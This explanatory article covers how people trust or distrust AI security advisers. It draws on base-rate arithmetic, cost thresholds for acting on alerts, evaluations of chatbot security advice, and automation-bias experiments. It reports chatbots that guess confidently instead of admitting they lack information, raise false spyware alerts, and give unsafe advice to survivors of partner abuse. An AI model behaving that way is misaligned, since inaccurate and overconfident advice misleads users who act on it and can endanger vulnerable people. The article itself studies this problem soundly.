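# Over-trust and under-trust in AI security advisers: how people respond to alerts that may be false

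## What AI security advisers do and what well-placed trust means

An AI security adviser is a program that tells a person whether something on a computer or phone may be a threat, explains why, and recommends what to do. Examples include browser warnings that give written reasons and chatbots asked "Have I been hacked?" These programs sometimes warn about harmless things and miss dangerous ones. How much harm these errors cause depends a good deal on whether the reader obeys every warning, ignores most of them, or can tell correct warnings from false ones. Researchers studied the same problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before language models existed.

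Suppose a home user finds an unfamiliar program on a laptop and asks a chatbot what it is. The chatbot replies that the program is probably spyware (software that secretly records what people do on a machine), adds that it starts with the computer and connects to the internet, and recommends wiping the laptop. That may be sound advice if the program is spyware, but if it is a printer utility that the manufacturer installed, the user loses a day and possibly photographs stored nowhere else. The reply could be identical in both cases, so the user may not be able to tell from it whether the advice is sound.

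### Why people ask

Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google with a member at University College London, studied what leads people to seek this kind of help. For *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, they searched more than two billion posts written between 2021 and 2025 on Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic-based communities. They trained a language model to pick out posts asking for help with a privacy, safety or security problem, and it found about four million, by 2.7 million users. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 93% of the posts had been correctly identified. Scams were the most common topic, at 29%. Suspected break-ins to an account or device, the laptop user's worry, made up 16%.

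The team also read 250 posts closely to see what kind of help the writers wanted. In 66% of these, the writers wanted to understand what was happening, whether anyone else had seen it, or whether something was safe. In 40% they wanted to know what to do next, and in 19% they wanted comfort or a chance to vent, usually alongside one of the other two. Standard security tips would have been little use to many of them. One person had already changed a password, logged out every device and turned on two-factor authentication, and the intruder was still getting in. Another could not understand why anyone would break into a Spotify account with nothing of value in it. Confusion was the main emotion in 32% of all the posts and fear in 16%.

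So the typical person asking does not understand what they are looking at and will struggle to judge the answer. An adviser that gives a verdict, a reason and an instruction provides what they asked for, whether or not the verdict is true. The wish for comfort creates the opposite risk, because a reassuring answer about a real intrusion leaves the intruder in place.

Reddit's users are younger and more American than the general public. Thomas and colleagues had only the opening post of each discussion, so nobody knows how many of the suspicions were correct. The number of posts peaked at 102,000 in January 2025 and then fell. The researchers guess that people had begun asking chatbots instead. That is plausible, because security questions turn up in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* reports that "scam checks" account for around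 15 million ChatGPT messages a month.

### What each kind of adviser can see

The advisers in use in 2026 differ in the information available to them, which matters more than the differences in how well they write.

A browser warning is based on the web page. Google's *Chrome Security* describes how Chrome detects fake technical-support pages, which claim a computer has a fault and urge the owner to call for help. When a page does something typical of these scams, such as trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's own machine. The model extracts signals such as what the page seems to be for. Safe Browsing, Google's service for blocking dangerous sites, then makes the final decision. Google's *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* announced an extension of the method to sites that use fake viruses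 or fake giveaways. The method provides direct evidence about the page but none about any phone call that sent the user there, and a page that sets off none of the triggers may never reach the model.

Scam checkers assess messages. Some are built into a phone's calling or messaging app, while others require the user to submit something. *Scam-checking just got easier* (2026), from the security firm Malwarebytes, describes the firm's checker that runs inside ChatGPT. Once the user has connected it, they can paste in a text, an email or a link. McAfee's *Now Available* announced a similar product. Unlike a chatbot alone, such a checker can draw on its maker's records of known threats, but it has no information about whether the user ordered the parcel mentioned in a message.

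A general chatbot has only what the user supplies. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes how a company investigator pasted a screenshot of a text message from fake TikTok recruiters into ChatGPT, which correctly identified it as a scam. OpenAI adds that the model helped people recognise the scam in every operation in the report. But those were all real scams, so a model that called everything a scam would have done just as well. In the laptop case the chatbot has even less information, only a program's name and perhaps a description. It has not examined the file, and it has no information about the printer unless the user mentions it.

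Agents, which are language models that can operate software as well as talk, could close some of that gap. Thomas and colleagues suggest that an agent might read what is on the screen, such as the current permission settings, and change those settings. An agent on the laptop could check where the program is installed and who published it. These checks would not necessarily show why the program is there, because an employer's monitoring tool and a stalker's may do much the same things but differ in who agreed to what. An agent with permission to wipe the laptop would also remove the pause in which the user might have reconsidered.

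### Alerts, trust and reliance

An alert is a warning from the adviser that something is or may be a threat. It is a true alert if the threat is real and a false alert (a false positive) if the thing is harmless. A missed threat (a false negative) is a real danger that the adviser does not flag or describes as safe. Either error can mislead users, who may act on a false alert or take the absence of an alert as proof of safety.

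The vocabulary for those responses comes from research on industrial and aviation systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described people's dealings with automation using four terms. "Use" was switching it on or off, "misuse" was relying on it too much, and "disuse" was neglecting it. "Abuse" was designers and managers automating a job without considering the effect on the people still doing it. They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often occur because designers trade false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the events are. In their terms, wiping a laptop because of a printer utility is misuse. Ignoring a true warning because earlier ones were false is disuse, and the fault then lies partly with whoever set the alarm.

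Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the other party will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the adviser's output decide what you do. Over-trust is trust beyond what the system's abilities warrant, and under-trust (they called it distrust) is trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of over-trust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of under-trust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

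Calibration is the match between trust and ability. Because a match on average is not enough, Lee and See added resolution, meaning how far trust moves when ability changes, and specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. Suppose a chatbot judges suspicious text messages correctly 95% of the time and unfamiliar programs 65% of the time. Someone who asks about both equally often, and trusts it as if it were right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated on average but trusts it too little on text messages and too much on programs. For a security adviser, the case-by-case match is the one that matters, because people act on individual judgments, such as when they decide whether to wipe a laptop.

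### Measuring whether people can tell

To test whether a person is calibrated in this way, an experimenter needs to give advice that is sometimes wrong and record what the person does each time. Each decision then falls into one of four cells.

| | User follows the advice | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

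When the advice is an alert, the table gives the share of true alerts that the user follows and the share of false alerts that the user follows. In a good result, the first share is high and the second is low. Either share alone is of little use. For example, two invented users, Anna and Ben, each receive 200 alerts, of which 180 are true and 20 are false.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts followed | 171 of 180 (95%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
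| False alerts followed | 19 of 20 (95%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Right decisions overall | 172 of 200 (86%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
| Right decisions if only half the alerts were true | 50% | 82.5% |

Anna's respectable 86% reflects the adviser's accuracy rather than her own judgment. She follows true and false alerts at exactly the same rate, so the one alert in twenty she refuses is no more likely to be false than the rest. She would have scored 90% by obeying every alert without reading it. When the adviser gets worse, as in the last row, her score falls to 50%, while Ben, with the same habits as before, still decides correctly about four times in five.

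Researchers have been slow to take this into account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither figure would distinguish someone like Anna from a user who can tell good advice from bad unless the experimenter also split it by whether the advice was right. Thirteen of the 22 measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. If a study measures only over-reliance, any change that makes people ignore the adviser will look like an improvement.

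Some researchers combine the two rates in a single score. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 comparison of ways to improve people's use of language models, divides reliance on correct advice by reliance on wrong advice. Anna would score 1, meaning she does not distinguish true alerts from false ones, and Ben would score about 3.2. Reporting both rates is safer, because a user who followed 19% of true alerts and 6% of false ones would also score 3.2 while ignoring about four in five real threats.

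If the laptop user had already decided that the program was spyware, following the chatbot's recommendation is agreement, and we learn little from it about the chatbot's influence. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore take the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and count how often people switched to correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice. This measure requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the experiments. The two-step procedure suits chatbots, which people often consult with a hunch already in mind, better than browser warnings, which interrupt people who may have had no opinion about the page.

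### Why asking about trust is not enough

Asking people how far they trust the adviser would be much easier, but their answers predict their behaviour poorly. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that measured both people's stated trust in an automated system and how often they used it or went along with it. The average correlation was .15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual results ran from −.23 to .71, and the .71 came from six participants. The later journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), added that when a system became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use. An adviser's maker who measured success by a trust questionnaire would therefore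 overestimate how much use had increased.

According to Lee and See, whether people act on their trust or distrust of automation depends on time pressure, workload, the effort it takes to use the automation and their confidence in their own judgement. Someone who distrusts a chatbot but doesn't otherwise know what a program is may still follow the chatbot's recommendation.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to that situation, but with science and logic puzzles instead of security. Students discussed four questions with a language model that always argued for the wrong answer, and they saw the right answer after each conversation. Asked at the end how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question, chosen because the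 student was unsure of it, 61% adopted the model's answer, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. Another group, whose model had always been right, rated it only 4.1 but went along with it 95% of the time. The ratings ranked the two models correctly but were far too low to predict how often people would comply with either.

Other evidence on AI advice is more mixed. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also followed it more. The correlation across all participants was .425, much stronger than Patton's average. Within each group that saw the same type of explanation, however, the correlation was negative, though in one group it was weak enough to be due to chance. The overall figure may therefore reflect differences between the groups more than differences between trusting and wary people. The mismatch between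 opinion and use was clearer in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), where students said in interviews that AI made up facts and was weak at mathematics, but still relied on it heavily because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert.

Consumers describe something similar about themselves. F-Secure, which sells security software and so has an interest in the subject, reports a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in *AI chatbots* (2026). Among chatbot users, 89.5% said that checking the answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but 70.1% said they checked only sometimes, rarely or never. F-Secure attributes the gap to automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated cue instead of looking for other information. A simpler cause of some of the gap may be the lack of a reliable source to check against, which was the most common reason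 people gave for not checking (37.5%). Of those who did check, one in five asked the same chatbot again.

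## How often an alert is wrong and when acting on it makes sense

An adviser's detection rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and its false-alert rate is the share of harmless things that do. The laptop user needs the predictive value, which is the probability that an alert is true. It can be low even when the detection rate is high and the false-alert rate is low, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the adviser examines.

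Suppose an adviser examines 10,000 items, such as files or messages, and 1% of them are threats. It detects 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items. These invented figures give the following counts.

| | Threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or about 16%, are true, even though the adviser is right about 95% of threats and 95% of harmless items. There are 99 harmless items for every threat, so the 5% of harmless items that it wrongly flags outnumber all the threats.

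If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alert rate, then

predictive value = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are threats and set off an alert. The bottom adds the share that are harmless but also set one off. In the example, this gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16.

With the same adviser, about 2% of alerts would be true if one item in 1,000 were a threat, 68% if one in ten were, and 95% if half were. An alert from a program that scans every file is therefore less likely to be true than an identical alert about one file that the user had good reason to suspect. People who ask a chatbot about a strange program have usually noticed something odd, so their base rate is probably above 1%, though nobody knows by how much.

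In this example, the absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. Only 5 of the 9,410 items that set off no alert are threats, about one in 1,900, but that is mostly because threats are rare. If half of all items were threats, one in twenty items that set off no alert would be a threat, so someone with strong grounds for suspicion should be less reassured by the absence of an alert.

### The base rate in computer security

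The argument has been familiar in computer security since 2000, when *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied it to systems that watch computers for break-ins. Axelsson, who wrote the paper, starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson admitted that this answer was surprising. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

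Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two break-ins occur daily and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alert rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. The detection rate mattered much less: with a false-alert rate of one in 100,000, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowered the share of true alerts only from 66% to 58%. Knowing that a product is claimed to catch 99% of threats is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe its alerts.

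More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false-alert rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alerts than its developers had expected, a problem they later traced to the base rate.

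### When to act

A 16% chance that a threat is real can be more than enough reason to act or far too little, depending on the action's downsides and the harm it would prevent.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let C be the cost of acting when the thing is harmless, and L the loss that acting prevents when the threat is real, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. Someone who acts loses C if the thing is harmless, which makes an average loss of (1 − p)C. Someone who does nothing loses L if the threat is real, which makes an average loss of pL. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

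p > C / (C + L)

Here is the rule applied to two things the laptop user might do, again with invented costs.

| | Change a password | Wipe the laptop without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting needlessly (C) | $5 | $2,000 |
| Loss that acting prevents (L) | $500 | $3,000 |
| Act if the probability exceeds | about 1% | 40% |
| Average loss from acting, at 16% | $4 | $1,678 |
| Average loss from not acting, at 16% | $81 | $483 |

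The user should change the password but not wipe the laptop, at least for now, even though the alert is equally likely to be true in both columns. It is therefore more useful to ask what to do, given that the alert may be wrong, than to ask whether to believe it. For the same reason, an adviser might do well to recommend easy, reversible steps first.

The user can also lower C, the cost of a needless wipe. If copying the photographs to an external drive reduces it to $200, the threshold drops to about 6%, so wiping makes sense at 16%.

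Few people could price their photographs exactly, but they may not need to. Changing the password would be worthwhile even if the user's estimate of the probability were several times too high. The rule is based on average losses, so someone who could not afford to lose $3,000 might reasonably wipe the laptop at a probability below 40%.

### Getting a second opinion

The laptop user could also run a second check before wiping anything. Suppose this check has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alerts and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 90 of the 115 confirmed alerts would then be real threats, so the probability that a confirmed alert is real is about 78%, up from 16% after the first check and well above the 40% needed to justify wiping the laptop.

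If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls back to 1%, because the two results cancel out. But someone who acts only when both checks flag a threat will act on about 90 of the original 100 threats instead of 95.

All this depends on the checks being independent, which means that when one is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong too. Asking the same chatbot again, as some people in F-Secure's survey did, is not an independent check. If it took the printer utility for spyware because its training data contained little about printer software, or because the user had described the program as "hidden", the cause of the error is still there the second time. Suppose that, when asked again, it repeats 98% of its true alerts and 90% of its false ones. The probability that the alert is true then rises only from 16% to 17%.

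Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 requests for security or privacy advice to five language models, ten times each. Meta's Llama 4 was the most consistent, giving answers that broadly agreed with one another on 97% of the requests, but it also gave the worst answers. Asking a chatbot the same question again can therefore expose unreliability on that question if the answer changes, but a repeated answer may still be wrong.

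Asking a chatbot to grade its own work has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used three of the models as graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave its own answers the highest average score.

A different company's chatbot is a better choice, but it may have learned from much of the same material. *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 and Gemini on questions that GPT-4 had answered badly and found the same patterns of error. The test left out questions that GPT-4 had answered well, so the results do not show how often the models fail on the same questions overall.

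A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. The laptop user could look for the program's name on the printer manufacturer's website or see whether the file carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Someone who gets a message that appears to come from their bank could call the number printed on their bank card.

### Where to set the threshold for an alert

A typical detector gives each item a score for how suspicious it looks and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) covers the usual way to plot this trade-off, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows a system's detection rate at each false-alert rate. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its existing curve, so catching more threats at the same false-alert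 rate requires a better detector.

The next table shows three settings for one invented detector, which again examines 10,000 items, including 100 threats. The last two rows use the costs from the password and laptop examples and assume that users act on every alert.

| | Strict | Middle | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| False-alert rate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Missed threats | 20 | 5 | 1 |
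| False alerts | 99 | 495 | 1,980 |
| Predictive value | 45% | 16% | 5% |
| Total loss if users change a password | $10,495 | $4,975 | $10,400 |
| Total loss if users wipe a laptop | $258,000 | $1,005,000 | $3,963,000 |

The middle setting is the best of the three for password changes but very costly for wiping laptops. Users who ignored every alert to wipe a laptop would lose $300,000 to the 100 threats, less than a third of what users who obeyed every alert would lose. For laptop wipes, only the strict setting does better than having no detector. An adviser that uses one threshold for every kind of recommendation will therefore set it badly for some of them.

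The vendor's costs may differ from the user's. When a false alert leads someone to wipe a laptop, the user bears nearly all the loss and may never learn that the alert was false. The user is more likely to find out about a missed threat, and may blame the product for it. Suppose a false alert costs the vendor 50 cents in customer support and a missed threat costs it $50 in lost business. By the same rule as before, the vendor minimizes its own costs by raising an alert whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1%, even if the alert recommends an action that makes sense for the user only above 40%. Frequent alerts may also make a security product look active and useful.

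People may switch off a product that keeps bothering them, which limits how many false alerts it can give. Preferring false alerts to missed attacks can be sensible. The researchers who built the malicious-command detector argued for this because human analysts could sort through the extra alerts. But home users have no analysts, and the person who receives the alert usually knows little about what it means.

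Users of a general chatbot cannot see or adjust such a threshold. The chatbot's training and instructions still affect how readily it calls something dangerous, and a developer that penalises missed threats more heavily than false alarms is likely to get a more alarmist chatbot.

### How good AI security advice is

To work out how far to believe a chatbot's alerts, we would need its detection rate and false-alert rate on the kinds of things people ask about. The main studies of AI security advice looked at whether answers to security questions were correct and, in some cases, complete and safe to follow, but they did not measure either rate.

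The largest set of expert ratings comes from *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (final version 2025), in which Prakash, Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's answers to 900 questions of the kind ordinary users ask. They found no fault with 415 answers (46%) and judged 73% to be accurate. Accuracy was lower on how-to questions (69%) and on questions about antivirus software (61%).

NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* lists the recurring problems in the advice, including outdated guidance, wrong steps in instructions and too much enthusiasm for security products. In one error, Gemini itself raised a false alert by describing a genuine alert feature of AVG, an antivirus program, as a likely scam.

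The models in that study are now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. Kim and colleagues tested newer models on questions from real users. They found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy in WildChat and chose 270 that asked for advice, spread evenly over nine topics. For each request they prepared a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and three language models used the checklists to score the answers out of 10. A score of 7 or more counted as good.

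| Model | Average score | Requests answered well | Requests answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97% |

The best models clearly give good general advice, and their makers have since replaced all three with newer ones. Llama 4 made some basic mistakes, such as reading "dox" (to publish someone's private details) as the antibiotic doxycycline. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a cheap adviser built on such a model may be much worse than the chatbots most people know.

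These scores are not directly comparable with the expert ratings of GPT-4. A high score means that an answer covered most of its checklist, but the answer can still contain an error. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave two contradictory answers to a question about HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, and both scored at least 9. According to one answer, HTTPS encrypts the connection and confirms the site's domain, while according to the other, it only encrypts the connection.

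Few of the prompts resembled the laptop user's question, either. In a separate sample of 450 security and privacy prompts from the same collection, only about seven were requests for the model to assess a possible weakness or danger, such as whether a particular website was safe.

The laptop user's problem is that the chatbot lacks information about that particular laptop. General knowledge of security is no longer the main weakness. RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, put 625 questions that tested recall to language models and to 279 people attending its 2025 event, and most of the models outscored the human experts.

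### Advice about spyware and abusive partners

That lack of context matters most when the person behind the threat is close to the victim. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied advice for people whose partners or former partners use technology to spy on or harass them, in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for survivors of domestic abuse, Ruth and Aimee, on questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research.

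The researchers checked 268 answers against guidance from support organisations and other authoritative sources, and found fault with 86% of them. An answer failed if it was inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in any respect, so a failed answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Still, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, and the specialist chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

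Some of the errors would lead directly to false alerts or missed threats. In ten cases, chatbots listed static on phone calls, strange text messages or pop-ups as signs of spyware. The researchers, who help run clinics for survivors, had not found these signs reliable. Someone who believed the list could conclude from a bad phone line that a partner was spying on them. In 21 cases, the chatbots left out a much better clue, a partner who knows too much about what the person does on the phone.

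Other answers recommended the wrong remedy. Chatbots suggested a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address, in 21 cases where it would not have helped, including some where spyware was already on the device. They also failed to explain that spyware can sometimes survive a factory reset, or that restoring old apps from a backup can bring it back. A user who followed all the instructions might wrongly believe the phone was clean.

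Acting on a true alert can also be dangerous. The researchers counted 80 cases in which a chatbot failed to warn that making changes might lead the abuser to escalate. In the rule for acting, L can be negative here, because removing the spyware may leave the survivor worse off than leaving it alone for a while. If so, even certainty that the spyware is real would not justify removing it straight away. The NYU team proposes testing AI advice by asking, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?"

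Survivors did not seem to notice which answers were flawed. The researchers asked 114 of them how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The 22 answers that the experts considered perfect did not score significantly better than the rest. With so few perfect answers, the study could easily have missed a difference, and the survivors were rating whether they could follow the advice rather than whether it was true. Phishing experiments have tested more directly what users do with wrong advice.

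GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also out of date, and the researchers did not use any reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Newer models may well do better, but concern about specialist chatbots has continued. *After Tech Harm, Can AI Help Heal?* (Levin, December 2026) reported on a University of Maryland review of 36 chatbots for domestic-violence survivors in 22 countries. Some of the chatbots did not ask follow-up questions, the obvious way to find out whether the abuser has access to the phone.

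### How often current models guess

A chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question can say so or guess. If it guesses that a program on a user's laptop is spyware, the user gets what looks like an alert but is no more reliable than a hunch.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It looks at the questions a model did not answer correctly and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of these that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 20 wrong and declined the other 20 would have a rate of 50%, even though it got only 20% of all the questions wrong.

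In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). So when asked about a program they have no information on, one leading chatbot might admit that it cannot tell, while another confidently calls the program spyware or declares it safe.

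The test measures factual knowledge rather than threat detection, so these percentages cannot be used as the false-alert rate in the formula. A model that often guesses at obscure facts may still be excellent at spotting a phishing message, because the evidence is in the message. The percentages are more relevant to the laptop user, who has given the model little more than the program's name.

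## Why people follow a false alert without checking it

A chatbot's guess that a printer utility is spyware does no harm until somebody acts on it. The laptop user could first spend a few minutes checking it against other evidence. Experiments on pilots and students suggest that many people skip such checks, even when the evidence against an alert is on a screen in front of them.

This habit is automation bias, which F-Secure blamed for the unchecked answers in its survey. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, linked it to two kinds of mistake. People make commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation from the automation, for example by wiping the laptop because of a printer utility. They make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the automation did not report it, such as real spyware that the antivirus program missed.

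### The false engine fire

The best-known demonstration is a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots who fly "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. The alerting system later displayed a fire message when no engine was on fire.

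Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it. The simulator may be part of the reason. Pilots practise for engine fires in simulators, where a fire message usually means that the instructor has started the exercise, and some may have responded as they would in training. Every pilot also had the alerting system, so these flights could not show how many would have shut down the engine without it. In a separate study that made a similar comparison, mentioned in Aviation Today, 75% of crews whose checklist automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, against 25% of pilots with a paper checklist.

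Some pilots also misremembered what they had seen. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that pilots in the 1998 study and in a later one justified the shutdown by citing several indicators of fire that they "remembered" but that had not been there. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience makes it more likely, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like and see what they expect. The pilots described these indicators after they had acted, so they may have believed in them at the time or filled them in later to make sense of the decision.

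The researchers tried to reduce the errors by making pilots accountable for their performance, but the attempt had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots check more and also feel more responsible.

### Eighty students and a gauge that was always right

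The pilots' instruments could in principle have been faulty. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment that removed this doubt. Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into the red, which happened 100 times in all.

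Half the students worked with an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. It gave the right instruction for 88 events, a wrong one for six, and no message for the remaining six. The gauges and the map on the same screen always showed the correct answer. The experimenters told these students so, and warned them that the aid could make both kinds of mistake.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
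|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 with no message | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, while 23.1% followed five and 23.1% followed all six. The students with the aid also missed more than 13 times as many of the unannounced events as the students without it, although both groups faced the same events. The scoring was lenient, since pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an event.

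Even so, the students did better with the aid than without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the gain and the loss would cancel out if the aid were wrong or silent on about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because students might have become more careful with a worse aid. But it shows how a habit that helps people when their adviser is good can lead them into more mistakes when it is poor. The invented security adviser in the last section was wrong in 84% of its alerts.

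The students distinguished true alerts from false ones a little better than Anna, the invented user who followed both equally often. They responded correctly to 94% of the events when the aid's instruction was right, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. But their overall score was almost exactly the 88 they would have got by obeying every message and otherwise doing nothing.

The students with the aid relied on it even when it was plainly wrong, but excessive faith in it does not explain this, because they thought it was worse than it was. On average, they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct and that it was 81% reliable at announcing events. The true figure for both was 94%. All of them also remembered that the gauges were accurate.

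Differences between individual students were less paradoxical. According to the report's table of correlations, the more often students thought the aid was wrong, the fewer of its wrong instructions they tended to follow (−.44), although the report's text describes the opposite relation. Commission errors correlated most strongly (.66) with a feeling that the aid let students off-load responsibility for the task. The students answered these questions at the end, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

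### Not looking, or looking and disregarding

Someone who follows a false alert despite contrary evidence may never have looked at the evidence, or may have looked at it and given it too little weight because a computer disagreed. The difference matters to designers because putting the evidence next to the alert should help people who do not look, but would do little for people who look and still believe the computer.

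Skitka tried to separate the explanations using three imaginary emergencies. Students read what a computer and a set of gauges each indicated and how often each was correct, then chose what to do. Because the students were given both readings, none of them could follow the computer simply because they hadn't checked the gauges.

In the airplane study, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices. The stated reliability of each source varied from 50% to 90%, and the nearest airport was either close or far. A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and one that followed the gauges scored −1, so an unbiased group would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. They generally chose the more reliable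 source, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference.

The average combines students who leaned towards the gauges with others who leaned towards the computer. The most common individual scores were −.33 and +.33, which correspond to following one source in 12 of the 18 choices. Skitka looked for personality traits that might explain this difference and found a weak link with closed-mindedness, but it did not reappear in the other two studies.

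Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not look at the evidence. That is good news if true, because making people notice evidence would be much easier than changing how they weigh it. But the argument is indirect. A student who reads "the computer is right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%" can easily tell which to follow, but a pilot facing a fire message has no such figures and very little time, and may look at the evidence and still weigh it badly. The study does show that people have no fixed preference for computers.

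### A preference for doing something

Perhaps people who are unsure prefer to act, whether or not the advice comes from a computer. This could also explain why they followed the false messages, which in most of the simulated flights told them to act while the gauges implied that no action was needed. The airplane study could not test this explanation, because both sources recommended turning off an engine.

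In the car study, 69 students imagined driving home at night. Half read that the car's computer warned of a loss of oil pressure and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. The other half read the reverse. In a safe neighbourhood, students tended to follow whichever source recommended stopping, even when that source was less reliable. This preference disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping had its own risks.

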